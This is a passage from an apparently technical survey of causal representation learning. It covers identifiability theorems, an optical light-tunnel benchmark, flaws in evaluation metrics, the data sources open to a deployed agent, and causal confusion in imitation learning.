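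Ng and colleagues show that the analyst can learn more from more environments. The interventions that produce these environments can be perfect or imperfect, can act on one factor or several, and can have unknown targets. The mixing function only has to be smooth and invertible. Each factor is a function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise, and this function can't be linear in every environment.

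Their proof finds the arrows by starting with factors that have no effects. Suppose that the lamps respond to the clouds along a curve f, so V₂ = f(V₁) + U₂, and that nothing responds to the lamps. The log probability contains V₂ only through the term

−(V₂ − f(V₁))² / (2·Var(U₂))

The log probability is a parabola when plotted against V₂, and its width is the same for every value of V₁. Its shape is more complicated when plotted against V₁, because f is curved. If the environments differ enough, the analyst can use this contrast to find a factor that affects none of the others. She then identifies its direct causes, sets it aside and repeats these steps with the remaining factors. At each step, she chooses the model with the fewest links among those that fit the data.

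This recovers the whole causal graph, but a recovered factor can still be mixed with any of its direct causes that also directly affect everything the factor affects. In the chain, the clouds don't affect the moths directly, so the recovered brightness depends on brightness alone. But the recovered number of moths can also depend on brightness, because the moths affect nothing. If two independent factors both cause a third, the analyst recovers the two causes separately but may get the third mixed with both.

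In 2023, Jin and Syrgkanis reached the same level of recovery for imperfect interventions on single factors with known pairs, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge in their revised version of April 2026. Dropping the restriction to known pairs requires more data. The theorem requires at least 8 environments for the two factors of the street and at least 56 for a chain of ten factors, and the environments must differ in sufficiently varied ways. The tests were small simulations with three factors, and the results matched the theory.

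### Fewer experiments by holding several factors constant

The worst-case count of one intervention per factor applies only to experiments on single factors. Lee and colleagues prove that, in linear models, the number of experiments can grow with the logarithm of the number of factors if each experiment holds several factors constant. For six factors, A to F, four experiments are enough:

| Experiment | Held constant | Still varying |
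|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | D, E, F |
| 2 | A, D, E | B, C, F |
| 3 | B, D, F | A, C, E |
| 4 | C, E, F | A, B, D |

In linear mixing, each factor moves the measurements along its own direction. The data from experiment 3 vary only along the directions of A, C and E, and the data from experiment 4 vary only along those of A, B and D, so the two experiments share only A's direction. Other pairs of experiments single out the remaining factors in the same way.

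The analyst can work out which factors each experiment held constant by counting how many directions each group of experiments has in common. As with measured variables, the targets must separate every pair of factors, which takes 13 experiments for 1,000 factors. Even if the factors were measured and the targets known, the number of experiments would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of factors.

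These experiments identify the factors but not the arrows between them. To find the arrows, Lee and colleagues use passive data recorded at two noise levels. Each factor's noise variance must change by a different ratio between the two levels, much as in Kivva and colleagues' condition on clusters. An experimenter therefore needs both interventions that hold factors exactly constant and a separate source of variation that changes all the noise variances by different ratios.

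Lee and colleagues also show how accuracy improves with the amount of data, which most of these theorems don't address. With n samples in total, p measurements and at most r factors varying in any one experiment, the typical error in a factor's estimated direction is at most proportional to

√(r · log(pn) / n)

Halving this error takes about four times as many samples. An earlier method for single-factor interventions had an error bound that shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving it would take sixteen times as many. To find the right graph, Lee and colleagues need every arrow's strength to exceed a threshold proportional to √(d² · log(pn) / n). Doubling the number of factors, d, therefore requires about four times as many samples to detect arrows of the same strength.

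The following table summarises the main theorems. "Full recovery" means the causal graph and all the factors, up to order and rescaling.

| Source | Main assumptions | Data needed | What the analyst recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear mixing and causal equations | Passive data, one perfect intervention per factor | Full recovery |
| Squires and colleagues | Same | Passive data, one imperfect intervention per factor | Which factors affect which, directly or indirectly |
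| Lee and colleagues | Same | Passive data at two noise levels, order log d experiments that each hold several factors constant | Full recovery |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial mixing | Passive data, one dataset per factor in which it is constant | The factors |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two factors, no fine-tuning | Passive data, one perfect intervention per factor | Full recovery |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any number of factors | Two perfect interventions per factor, in known pairs | Full recovery |
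| Varıcı and colleagues | Any number of factors | Passive data, two perfect interventions per factor, pairs unknown | Full recovery |
| Ng and colleagues | Curved causal equations, Gaussian noise | Many varied environments of any kind | The graph, and factors that may contain some of their direct causes |

### When actions are not the assumed interventions

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) raises an objection that applies to every row of the table. Even if the data identify a model, the model can wrongly predict the effects of actions if those actions are not the interventions it assumes.

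Suppose an analyst uses experiments with the control panel to learn the film-set model with the moths. The model correctly predicts that brighter lamps attract more moths. The technicians then replace the bulbs with LEDs that are equally bright but emit almost no ultraviolet light, which attracts many moths. The model treats this as an intervention on brightness alone and predicts that the moths will stay. But the new bulbs have also changed the equation for the moths, and most leave.

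The problem can also affect which factors the analyst recovers. Suppose the desk lamp has one knob that randomises a and another that randomises b, where a and b are the rotated mixtures of position and brightness. Squires and colleagues' method would return a and b as the factors from the resulting photographs. The model would correctly predict what the knobs do, but sliding the lamp by hand changes both a and b. An analyst who treats the slide as an intervention on a alone will wrongly predict that b stays the same.

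Data can sometimes reveal that an experiment was not what the analyst assumed. In Squires and colleagues' linear model, an intervention on one factor can make the data differ from passive data in at most two directions. They use this limit to build a statistical test, since a third direction would show that the experiment changed more than one equation. However, the knobs would pass this test, and it does not cover actions that nobody has tried.

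To test the model against a new action, the analyst has to decide beforehand which intervention the action represents. If she counts an action as an intervention on the lamps only when the results match her prediction, no result could contradict the model.

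## How causal representation methods perform on a real physical system

Researchers usually test causal representation methods on data simulated to satisfy the methods' assumptions. Such tests can illustrate a theorem, but they don't show whether its assumptions hold for real measurements, such as camera images. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on an optical experiment. They set the hidden factors themselves, so they knew what the methods should recover.

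### The light tunnel

The apparatus is a long chamber with a light source at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarising filters between them. The factors a method has to recover are the five controls: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs, and the filter angles θ₁ and θ₂. Other sensors record the light intensity at three points, the current the light source draws, and a noisy reading of each angle.

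The physics is simple. The brightness of each colour in the image rises roughly in proportion to its LED setting until the camera overexposes. The filters multiply the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β

where β is a positive constant for the light that leaks through even when the filters are at right angles. Turning one filter 60 degrees away from the other cuts the first term to a quarter, but turning both by 60 degrees changes nothing. The image's overall brightness therefore depends only on the difference between the angles. To find each angle separately, a method has to use the halo of reflections around the edge of the image.

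The images contain this information. Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images labelled with the true settings, and its predictions explained about 98% of the variance in the settings of 500 new images. They also built a noiseless simulation of the tunnel that produces an image and sensor readings for any setting of the five controls. Running each method on both real and simulated data helps separate problems with the real measurements from problems with the method.

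### Interventions on the five controls

The first method, by Buchholz and others, uses interventions. It assumes linear causal equations with Gaussian noise, so the researchers drew the control settings from a model of that kind. They took 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for each of five experiments that each shifted the average value of one control.

They scored the recovered factors with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, an evaluator pairs each learned coordinate with a different true factor, choosing the pairing with the highest average correlation (ignoring signs). That average is the MCC, and a perfect score is 1. In the desk-lamp example, the rotated coordinates a and b each have a correlation of 0.71 with both position and brightness, so their MCC would be 0.71 even though each mixes the two factors equally.

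The researchers scored the causal graph with the structural Hamming distance, which counts missing and extra arrows. A reversed arrow counts as two errors, one missing and one extra. The method gives a strength for every possible arrow, and the researchers kept as many arrows as the true graph has, which a user who didn't know the true graph couldn't do. Because the two graphs have the same number of arrows, every extra arrow is matched by a missing one, so each misplaced arrow adds two errors.

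| | Real images | Noiseless simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Factor recovery (MCC, 1 is best) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Errors in the graph (0 is best) | 7.6 | 2.0 |

The figures are averages over five training runs. With simulated images, every run misplaced exactly one arrow. With real ones, the runs misplaced nearly four arrows on average and produced very different graphs. A search over 54 combinations of training settings made little difference.

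Gamella and colleagues blame noise. The LEDs switch on and off 2,000 times a second to control their brightness, which interacts with the camera in complicated ways, and the camera adds noise of its own. The relative strength of this noise depends on the filter angles, so it isn't simply a random amount added to each image. The method's code assumes that the same factors always give the same image. It also has to detect small shifts in the hidden factors, and noise may obscure these shifts. But the simulation also smooths out some fine detail in the reflections, so noise is not the only difference between the real and simulated images.

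### Several sensors and sequences of images

The second method looks for factors that two sensors share. Gamella and colleagues paired the camera with three other sets of readings:

| Readings paired with the camera | Shared factors | Result on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Current, and light intensity in front of the second filter | Red, green, blue | Mostly recovered |
| Angle sensor 1 | θ₁ | Not recovered |
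| Angle sensor 2 | θ₂ | Not recovered |

R², averaged here over the two sensors' encoders, is the share of a factor's variance that a predictor can explain from the learned representation. With good training settings, it was about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue. For the angles, it mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

The theory would suggest that the angles are easier to recover than the colours. Different LED settings can give similar light and current readings, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. The angle readings satisfy this assumption, and each is almost a straight-line function of the angle. The encoders for the angle sensors learned to copy their input, but the image encoder did not learn to extract the angles. The same network scored 0.993 when the researchers trained it with the true angles as labels, so it was capable of extracting them. The researchers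 suspect that the colours were easier because a camera image already has separate red, green and blue channels, but they stress that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

The third method, CITRIS, learns from image sequences with known intervention targets. For this test, a program changed the controls over 100,000 steps. The green setting followed the red one, and blue followed green. The second filter turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red and away from it otherwise. At 70% of the steps, the program also set one randomly chosen control to a random value.

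Each part of the representation that CITRIS learns should predict its own factor with an R² near 1 and the others with an R² near 0. On real images, the R² for a part's own factor averaged 0.09, while the highest R² for any other factor averaged 0.62. Simulated images gave almost the same results, 0.12 and 0.64. The controls in these test images were independent of one another, so causal links between them can't explain why a part predicted the wrong factor.

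CITRIS's developers chose their best models using extra data with known true factors. Gamella and colleagues skipped this step because a real user wouldn't have such data. They saw no sign in the scores they computed during training that this had led them to pick worse models.

### Failure on easy images

Noise can't be the main reason the multi-view method and CITRIS failed, since both did about as badly on the noiseless simulation. Faulty code is also unlikely, because before the tests the researchers ran all three methods on synthetic data like those in the original papers, and the developers of two of the methods helped get the code working. The methods therefore seem to depend on details of the data or training that their theorems don't cover.

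Gamella and colleagues couldn't rule out that a different network or more images would have helped. The interventional method failed in early trials whenever the noise terms in the causal equations had a non-zero mean, though that choice seems harmless.

*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) tested another interventional method on artificial images of balls, and the results varied widely between runs. One run had an MCC of 0.98 and another 0.49. The poor runs also reconstructed the images badly, so a user could have discarded them without knowing the true factors. In Locatello and colleagues' 2019 experiment, by contrast, reconstruction error did not indicate which runs had separated the factors.

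The light tunnel has limits as a test. A program generated the causal relations between the controls, so the results don't show whether hidden factors in nature follow, say, linear equations. The experiment tests only the assumptions about how factors produce measurements. It also covers only one method from each family, and the researchers favoured methods with available code. They consider only failure informative. A method that can't handle this apparatus will probably struggle with more complicated scenes, but one that succeeds might still fail elsewhere.

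No published method seems to recover all five controls from the real images yet. Later papers have used the tunnel for different tasks. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts how the red LED affects a light sensor from measured variables. *CausalArena* (2026) tests how well methods find the causal graph of the tunnel's measured variables, which is already difficult. With interventional data, Hauser and Bühlmann's search method, GIES, found 72% of the true arrows, but only 42% of the arrows it drew were right. It made 71 errors in total, while a method that found no true arrows made 57.

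Other researchers have built better simulations, such as *CausalVerse* (2025), which provides realistic rendered images and videos with known factors and causal relations. Li and colleagues chose it for their 2026 experiments because they needed the true factors to score their results. Simulations like these let researchers test many more causal structures than the tunnel does, but they lack the measurement noise of a real camera.

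### Scores that mislead

R² and MCC can also make a representation look better or worse than it is. In the colour test, the learned representation predicted the second filter's angle with an R² of about 0.6, although the light and current readings don't depend on that angle. The controls affected one another, so even a perfect representation of the colours would have contained some information about the angle. The score alone therefore doesn't show that the method failed to separate the factors.

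Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, demonstrate the problem with three causally related factors. They wanted a representation of Z₁ alone and compared three models:

| Model | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ | T-MEX (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 | 0.12 |
| Poorly trained | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 | 1.18 |
| Deliberately mixed with Z₂ and Z₃ | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 | 2.00 |

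An evaluator who wanted a high R² for Z₁ and low values for Z₂ and Z₃ might well choose the third model, even though the researchers had deliberately mixed Z₂ and Z₃ into it.

The alternative metric, T-MEX, tests whether a learned coordinate still depends on a factor once all the other true factors are known. For the well-trained model, the coordinate should depend on Z₁ but not on Z₂ or Z₃. The score is the number of test results that differ from this pattern. If the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, even a perfect model will score up to 0.1 on average, because Z₂ and Z₃ can each produce a false alarm. T-MEX also tracked the error in a causal estimate that used the representation. However, it requires the true factors, and its accuracy depends on the statistical test used.

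MCC has a similar weakness when the factors are correlated. Suppose two factors have variance 1 and a model learns these mixtures:

ẑ₁ = 2z₁ + z₂, ẑ₂ = z₁ + 2z₂

If the factors are independent, the MCC is 2/√5, or 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the same model scores 0.99. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, prove that a mixed representation's score can approach 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1; Yao and colleagues overstate this when they claim that such a mixture scores 1. The interventional method's score of 0.891 on simulated images of the tunnel is therefore compatible with substantial mixing.

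Small samples can raise the score even when the representation contains no information about the factors. Joshi and colleagues generated random numbers unrelated to the factors, with one coordinate per factor and half as many coordinates as samples, and the MCC was 0.83. Among many random coordinates, some will match a factor by chance, and the metric uses the best matches.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the number of samples. For m coordinates and n samples, they estimate the score of pure noise as roughly

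√(2 ln m / n)

up to a constant factor. This gives 0.57 for five coordinates and ten samples, but only 0.20 for 4,096 coordinates and 400 samples. For the light tunnel's five coordinates and 6,000 test images, it gives about 0.02. Chance matches therefore had little effect on those results. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random representation alongside the learned one, which would expose the problem in any particular study.

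Joshi and colleagues also recommend R² for correlated factors, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. But Joshi and colleagues predict each factor from the whole representation, while Yao and colleagues predict it from the one part meant to contain Z₁. Predicting from the whole representation shows whether it has kept the information, but not whether it has separated the factors. The rotated coordinates a and b would get a perfect R², because together they determine both position and brightness.

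These weaknesses affect much of the published evidence. Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from major conferences and journals between 2020 and 2025. MCC was the most common metric, used in 25 papers.

### Gene perturbations without known factors

Biologists can carry out an unusually large number of interventions. Uhler and Zhang note that a genome-wide screen with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, can involve thousands of perturbations. The hidden factors might be a cell's shape or the amount and location of a protein in a microscope image. But nobody has a complete list of the true factors, so researchers can't compute MCC or count errors in the causal graph.

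Some measurements are also too coarse to recover the factors that matter. Uhler and Zhang's example is total cholesterol, which combines two types, LDL and HDL. No method can recover the two amounts from their total alone. The distinction matters because lowering LDL reduces the risk of heart disease, but lowering HDL does not have the same benefit.

Squires and colleagues' test on artificial data modelled on lung cancer cells helps show how many samples their method needs. But such a test isn't enough, because in the light tunnel experiments the interventional method did well on images from a simulator that other researchers had fitted to the real apparatus, yet failed on the real images.

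Researchers can test a model on real cells by holding back the results of some experiments, such as those that perturb two genes at once, and checking whether the model predicts them after training on the others. Uhler and Zhang want models that can predict the effects of untested perturbations, because no laboratory could test them all. The 20,000 human genes form almost 200 million pairs, and there are an estimated 10²⁴ drug-like molecules.

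However, a model can pass this test with the wrong factors. Suppose one intervention moves the desk lamp by one unit and another raises its brightness by one unit. In the rotated coordinates, the changes are as follows:

| Intervention | Change in a | Change in b |
|---|---|---|
| Move the lamp | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brighten the lamp | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0 | 1.41 |

Converting the last row back gives an increase of one unit in both position and brightness, which is correct, so a model that uses a and b predicts the combined intervention perfectly. That is enough for a biologist who only wants to decide which pairs of genes to test next. But if she assumes a is a single biological process and looks for a drug that changes it alone, she may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

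Researchers can also check one causal claim at a time. Uhler and Zhang discuss fibrosis, a stiffening of tissue in which some genes drive the disease while others only respond to it. If a method classifies a gene as a driver, researchers can suppress that gene and see whether the fibrosis changes.

Yao and colleagues used such a test on the ant videos, which come from a randomised trial and so provide a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. They trained 2,400 models to recognise grooming and kept those with an accuracy above 80%. Among these, models with a T-MEX score of 0 estimated the effect with significantly smaller errors than those with a score of 1.

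Whether a recovered factor is good enough also depends on the question. Yao and colleagues point out that an analyst can adjust for a hidden common cause even if she has recovered it on a distorted scale. But if the outcome is on a distorted scale, her estimate of the average effect can be wrong. For example, if a model recovers the cube of a protein's concentration, a treatment that doubles the concentration will seem to raise it eightfold.

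## What data a deployed agent can collect

The theorems assume that a particular kind of data is available, but a deployed agent can use only what its sensors, its actions and the people around it provide. For example, software that runs a commercial greenhouse might be able to open vents, switch on heaters and misters, and take photographs, and its owners might want to know why some tomato plants wilt.

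### Logs, times and sites

The greenhouse's logs record what the growers did before the software took over and how the plants fared. Logs are observational data and cost almost nothing. Their main weakness is hidden common causes, because growers react to things nobody writes down. If a grower opens the vents whenever she smells mould, the log will show open vents shortly before plants fall ill.

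Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, study learners that imitate an expert who observes different things than they do. Given a causal graph, their test determines whether demonstrations are enough for the learner to imitate the expert successfully. In a simulation in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ordinary imitation fell short of the expert's performance, while a method that used the causal graph matched it. But somebody has to supply the graph, and logs alone usually don't determine it.

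Most logs also contain times and places, which can be used to divide the data into environments. These environments help if the label's equation stays the same across them while its relation to the spurious features varies, as in stories A and B. In a single greenhouse, the environments are mainly the seasons, and heat, light and humidity all change together with the seasons.

Data from many sites can have the same problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the robot policy π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first. Site labels would not have helped, because neither site's data included the second instruction filmed from viewpoint A.

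For two sites with no viewpoints or tasks in common, their measure of the dependence between viewpoint and task is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks within the sites. If each site has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the dependence is 1, the maximum. With eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common tasks per site, C is 12 and the dependence falls to 0.25. Nobody can add this variety to old logs, but the owners of a new greenhouse can plan for it by moving the cameras around.

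### The agent's own actions

An agent produces interventional data when it chooses its actions at random, but not when it follows a rule such as opening the vents whenever the air is humid. Choosing at random between two settings sacrifices little performance on days when they look about equally good.

Many actions change several factors at once. Suppose that opening the vents for an hour lowers the temperature by 2 degrees and the humidity by 10 points. If fewer plants then wilt, either change could be responsible, and repeating the trial won't show which. If an hour of misting lowers the temperature by 1 degree and raises the humidity by 10 points, though, doing both lowers the temperature by 3 degrees and leaves the humidity unchanged, so the software can test temperature alone. This requires that the software have sensors for both factors and that the effects of the two actions add up.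 The test fails if the open vents also let in insects, since they could affect the plants too.

Before observing the plants, the software should list the factors that an action changes. Otherwise, no result could contradict its causal model, as Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*.

The software can't change other factors, such as the weather or the variety of tomato already in the ground. It can compare sunny weeks with cloudy ones, but this gives it data from different environments rather than from an experiment. If the factors are also hidden, the software may be unable to separate one it can't change from the others, because in the worst case the theorems for single-factor interventions require one intervention per factor. It can still randomise the misting to find out whether misting prevents wilting, even if it never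 learns what effect the weather has.

Some experiments can't be undone. In the running example, 20 trials on X2 were enough to distinguish story A from story B fairly reliably, but the label is 1 in about half of those trials under either story. If 1 means a dead plant, the trials kill about ten plants. That loss may be acceptable with tomatoes, but not with hospital patients. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that real environments may not offer accurate simulators or interactions that use few resources and can be reset.

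Choosing how a process starts is often safer than interfering halfway through. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) intervene only on the initial state because they consider interventions at arbitrary moments unrealistic for most real systems. In the greenhouse, the software could randomly assign seedlings to benches.

### Frames and sensors

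Photographs taken a few seconds apart, just before and after an action, can approximate a counterfactual pair, but wilting takes days, and the weather changes in that time too. The software can correct for this by choosing the misting days at random and taking photographs at the same intervals on the other days. If the leaves droop equally often with and without misting, the misting probably has no effect. This comparison uses ordinary interventional data, so it doesn't require the noise to stay fixed, but it can't show what would have happened to a particular plant under the other treatment.

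An extra sensor gives a second view of the same scene, which can help identify the factors that both sensors respond to. It can also measure a common cause that was previously hidden. A mould detector, for example, removes the need to assume that mould doesn't matter. Sensors cost money to buy and maintain, and each adds another feature that may be spurious.

### Edited and simulated inputs

An agent can edit a photograph and see whether its own prediction changes. This is an experiment on the prediction, so it shows which features the model uses, but not which cause wilting. As with the recoloured digits, a model trained on edited photographs learns to ignore whatever the programmer changed, even if it matters for wilting.

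Editing data can work well when people already know which features are irrelevant. Xing and colleagues found that edited data reduced simulated and real robots' reliance on shortcuts. *CofactVLA* (2026) applies a similar idea inside the model. To reduce the influence of familiar objects and layouts, it compares the robot's action with the action the robot would take without any instruction.

A simulator can provide interventional data and even exact counterfactual pairs, but only for the equations its programmers wrote. Simulated experiments will confirm the causal story they coded, whether or not it is true, and running more of them won't change that. Running a simulator is easy, but building an accurate one may require the causal knowledge that the agent lacks.

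### Asking an expert

Suppose each label in the running example is an expert's decision about a case with features X1 and X2, and the agent can ask for more decisions. In naturally occurring cases where the features conflict, the label matches X2 about 65% of the time under both stories. More labels for such cases therefore won't help the agent tell which story is true, even though these cases seem the most useful.

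The answers become useful if the agent sets both features by hand:

| Cases where the features conflict | Label sides with X1, story A | Label sides with X1, story B |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | 35% | 35% |
| Both features set by hand | 75% | 15% |

In story A, the expert follows X1 in 75% of cases, whatever X2 is. In story B, she follows X2 in 85% of cases, which leaves 15% for X1. Suppose the agent asks about ten such cases and chooses story A if at least five answers match X1. It will be wrong about 2% of the time if story A is true and about 1% of the time if story B is true.

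This works because the expert's decision is itself the label. Suppose instead that the label is wilting, which the expert only predicts. Story A is true, but she learned from the same pooled records and follows X2 in 85% of the hand-made conflicts, as the agent would expect if story B were true. Ten questions will therefore lead the agent to the wrong story about 99% of the time, and asking more only makes it more confident in that story. To find out what causes wilting, someone has to change the features of real plants.

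Expert answers also take up a skilled person's time, and some made-up cases may be too strange for her to judge sensibly.

### Records of other people's experiments

The software could also read about other people's greenhouse trials. Zhu notes that the text used to train language models contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. A report that randomising X2 left the label unchanged would rule out story B without a new experiment.

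Such a report is a second-hand account of interventional data. It helps only if the same equations hold in the agent's greenhouse and the researchers measured the same variables. It can also mislead if researchers publish only successful trials. If 100 teams test a useless treatment with a 5% false-alarm rate, about five will find an effect, and those may be the only reports the agent sees. Reading a report takes little effort, but checking whether the trial applies may require a local experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues mention scientific work in which a language model proposes experiments and a human scientist carries them out. This arrangement lets the model request missing results.

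The table summarises these sources:

| Source | Kind of data | Assumption most at risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Observational | No hidden common causes | Almost none |
| Times and sites | Observational, sorted by environment | Spurious relations vary while the label's equation stays the same | Almost none if recorded at the time |
| The agent's own actions | Interventional if random | Each action changes only the factors on the agent's list | Bad or irreversible outcomes |
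| Before-and-after frames | Approximately counterfactual | Nothing else changes between frames | Cameras, storage and waiting |
| Extra sensors | Observational, with several views | The agent knows which factors the sensors share | Equipment and maintenance |
| Edited inputs | Interventional for the model's prediction | The edit doesn't affect the label | Computing time |
| Simulated inputs | Interventional or counterfactual for the simulator | The simulator has the right equations | Building the simulator |
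| Expert answers | Interventional if the agent sets the features | The expert doesn't use the spurious cue | Skilled time |
| Written records | Reports of interventional data | The results apply in the new setting | Checking relevance |

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Many agents start by learning from logs of an expert's behaviour. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed how this can fail even when the predictions are very accurate.

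"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that show the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's braking well, but when the network controls the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may fail to brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.

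"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" compares identical networks trained on the same demonstrations, with or without a display of the expert's previous action, on two control tasks (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games. The networks given this display needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the display predicted new expert actions better but played worse.

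They also reported results from an earlier study by other researchers, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game:

| Network's input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

A developer who chose the network with the lower error on recorded driving would have picked the worse driver.

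de Haan and colleagues' remedy starts with a single network trained with random subsets of its input features hidden. The network therefore contains a policy for every subset. The agent then looks for the right subset in one of two ways. It can let the policies act and compare their total rewards, or it can ask the expert about situations where they disagree. These situations come from runs in which the policies themselves act, so features such as the brake light no longer follow the expert's decisions. That makes the questions more informative than questions about recorded conflicts.

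On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies in the environment identified the right features within tens of episodes. GAIL, another imitation method that practises in the environment, needed about 1,500 episodes to match this on Hopper. Asking the expert questions also helped on these two tasks. DAgger, an older method that repeatedly asks the expert what to do, needed hundreds of questions on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to get similar rewards. But asking the expert didn't help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

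Their method also relies on disentangled features. When they randomly rotated the inputs in MountainCar, the score fell from −137 to −145 after acting and from −140 to −165 after asking an expert. For images, they used an autoencoder to find the features, but passive data can't guarantee that such features are disentangled.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) pointed out that all these tests added the expert's previous action to the input. It found that networks can often infer this action from a series of observations, even when the input doesn't include it. In that case, hiding the brake light is not enough, because the car's recent movement also reveals whether the driver was braking.

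Later methods tried to avoid using rewards or questions to the expert. Pfrommer and colleagues randomise the initial state and hide features that show no sign of linking the state to the expert's actions. They prove that, under their assumptions, the method never hides a feature the expert uses. One assumption is that spurious information doesn't mislead the expert.

In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where experts looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving, then trained networks to attend to the same places. GABRIL's gain over behavioural cloning was 179% larger than the next-best method's on Atari and 76% larger in driving. They acknowledge that distractions can also attract an expert's gaze.

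Causal confusion persists in recent robot policies trained on large datasets. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trained robots on demonstrations that always began with two burgers on the table, one of which the operator packed before the fries. When a test began with only one burger, the robots went straight to the fries, apparently because a single burger on the table had always meant that the other was already packed.

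Searching through subsets of features is also difficult at this scale. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes an image representation with 153,600 numbers, which has far too many subsets to try. Selecting demonstrations more carefully can sometimes help instead. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and the background colour was correlated with the right direction to pull. After the researchers removed demonstrations they had identified as causing failures, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

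### Why an agent's own actions are not evidence

Once an agent starts to act, its records include its own choices as well as the expert's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why the agent has to treat the two differently. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on her records learns that the chosen box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random and treats its choice like one of hers, it becomes certain of finding the prize, even though the true chance is 50%.

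The expert's choice is evidence because the prize's location caused it. The model's random choice had no such cause, so the model should treat it as an intervention:

P(location | do(choice)) = P(location)

Ortega and colleagues also tested this with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. Suppose an agent that imitates her picks arm 3 and wins nothing. Bayes' rule then gives these chances that arm 3 is the best:

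| How the agent treats its choice | At first | After choosing arm 3 | After winning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| As an intervention | 20% | 20% | 8% |

An agent that treats its choice as evidence becomes more confident in arm 3 even though the arm gave no reward. It is then more likely to choose arm 3 again, which raises its confidence further. Such agents settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs. In three runs where the agents treated their choices as interventions, they mostly chose the best arm by the end.

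The effect of an intervention depends on the causal graph, so an agent that doesn't know whether story A or story C is true can find out by setting X1, as long as its records distinguish the values it set from those that arose naturally.

The same point applies to language models, whose words are actions while the user's words are observations. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on data that includes its own output will reinforce its false beliefs.

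They propose training in which the agent acts first and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what she would have done. The agent learns from her answer but continues from its own action. Logs can't provide this, because once the agent departs from the recorded action, the log no longer shows what would have happened next. In 2021 they considered learning such behaviour from logs alone an open problem that required assumptions about the hidden facts. The errors from learning from logs can be negligible if the agent's observations soon reveal those facts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) adds that an agent can learn most of a task from logs and then remove the false beliefs with a little more training online.

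### What a robust agent must know

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it can adapt to changes in its environment. They measure its performance by regret, the gap between its expected score and the best possible score. In their setting, the agent knows what has changed and makes a decision that doesn't affect the environment, such as predicting a label. The changes are interventions that set or transform variables, or random mixtures of such interventions.

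They prove that if the agent has zero regret after every such change, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its score. This holds for almost all environments where the best decision depends on the environment. The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose the agent must predict the label without seeing the features. With probability p, an intervention sets X1 to 1, and otherwise it sets the label to 0. In story A, the label is 1 with probability 0.75p, so the best prediction switches from 0 to 1 when p passes two thirds. In stories B and C, setting X1 doesn't affect the label, so the label is 1 with probability 0.5p, which never exceeds one half. The point at which the agent switches therefore shows whether X1 causes the label.

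If the regret is small but not zero, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may lack some weak arrows. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes.

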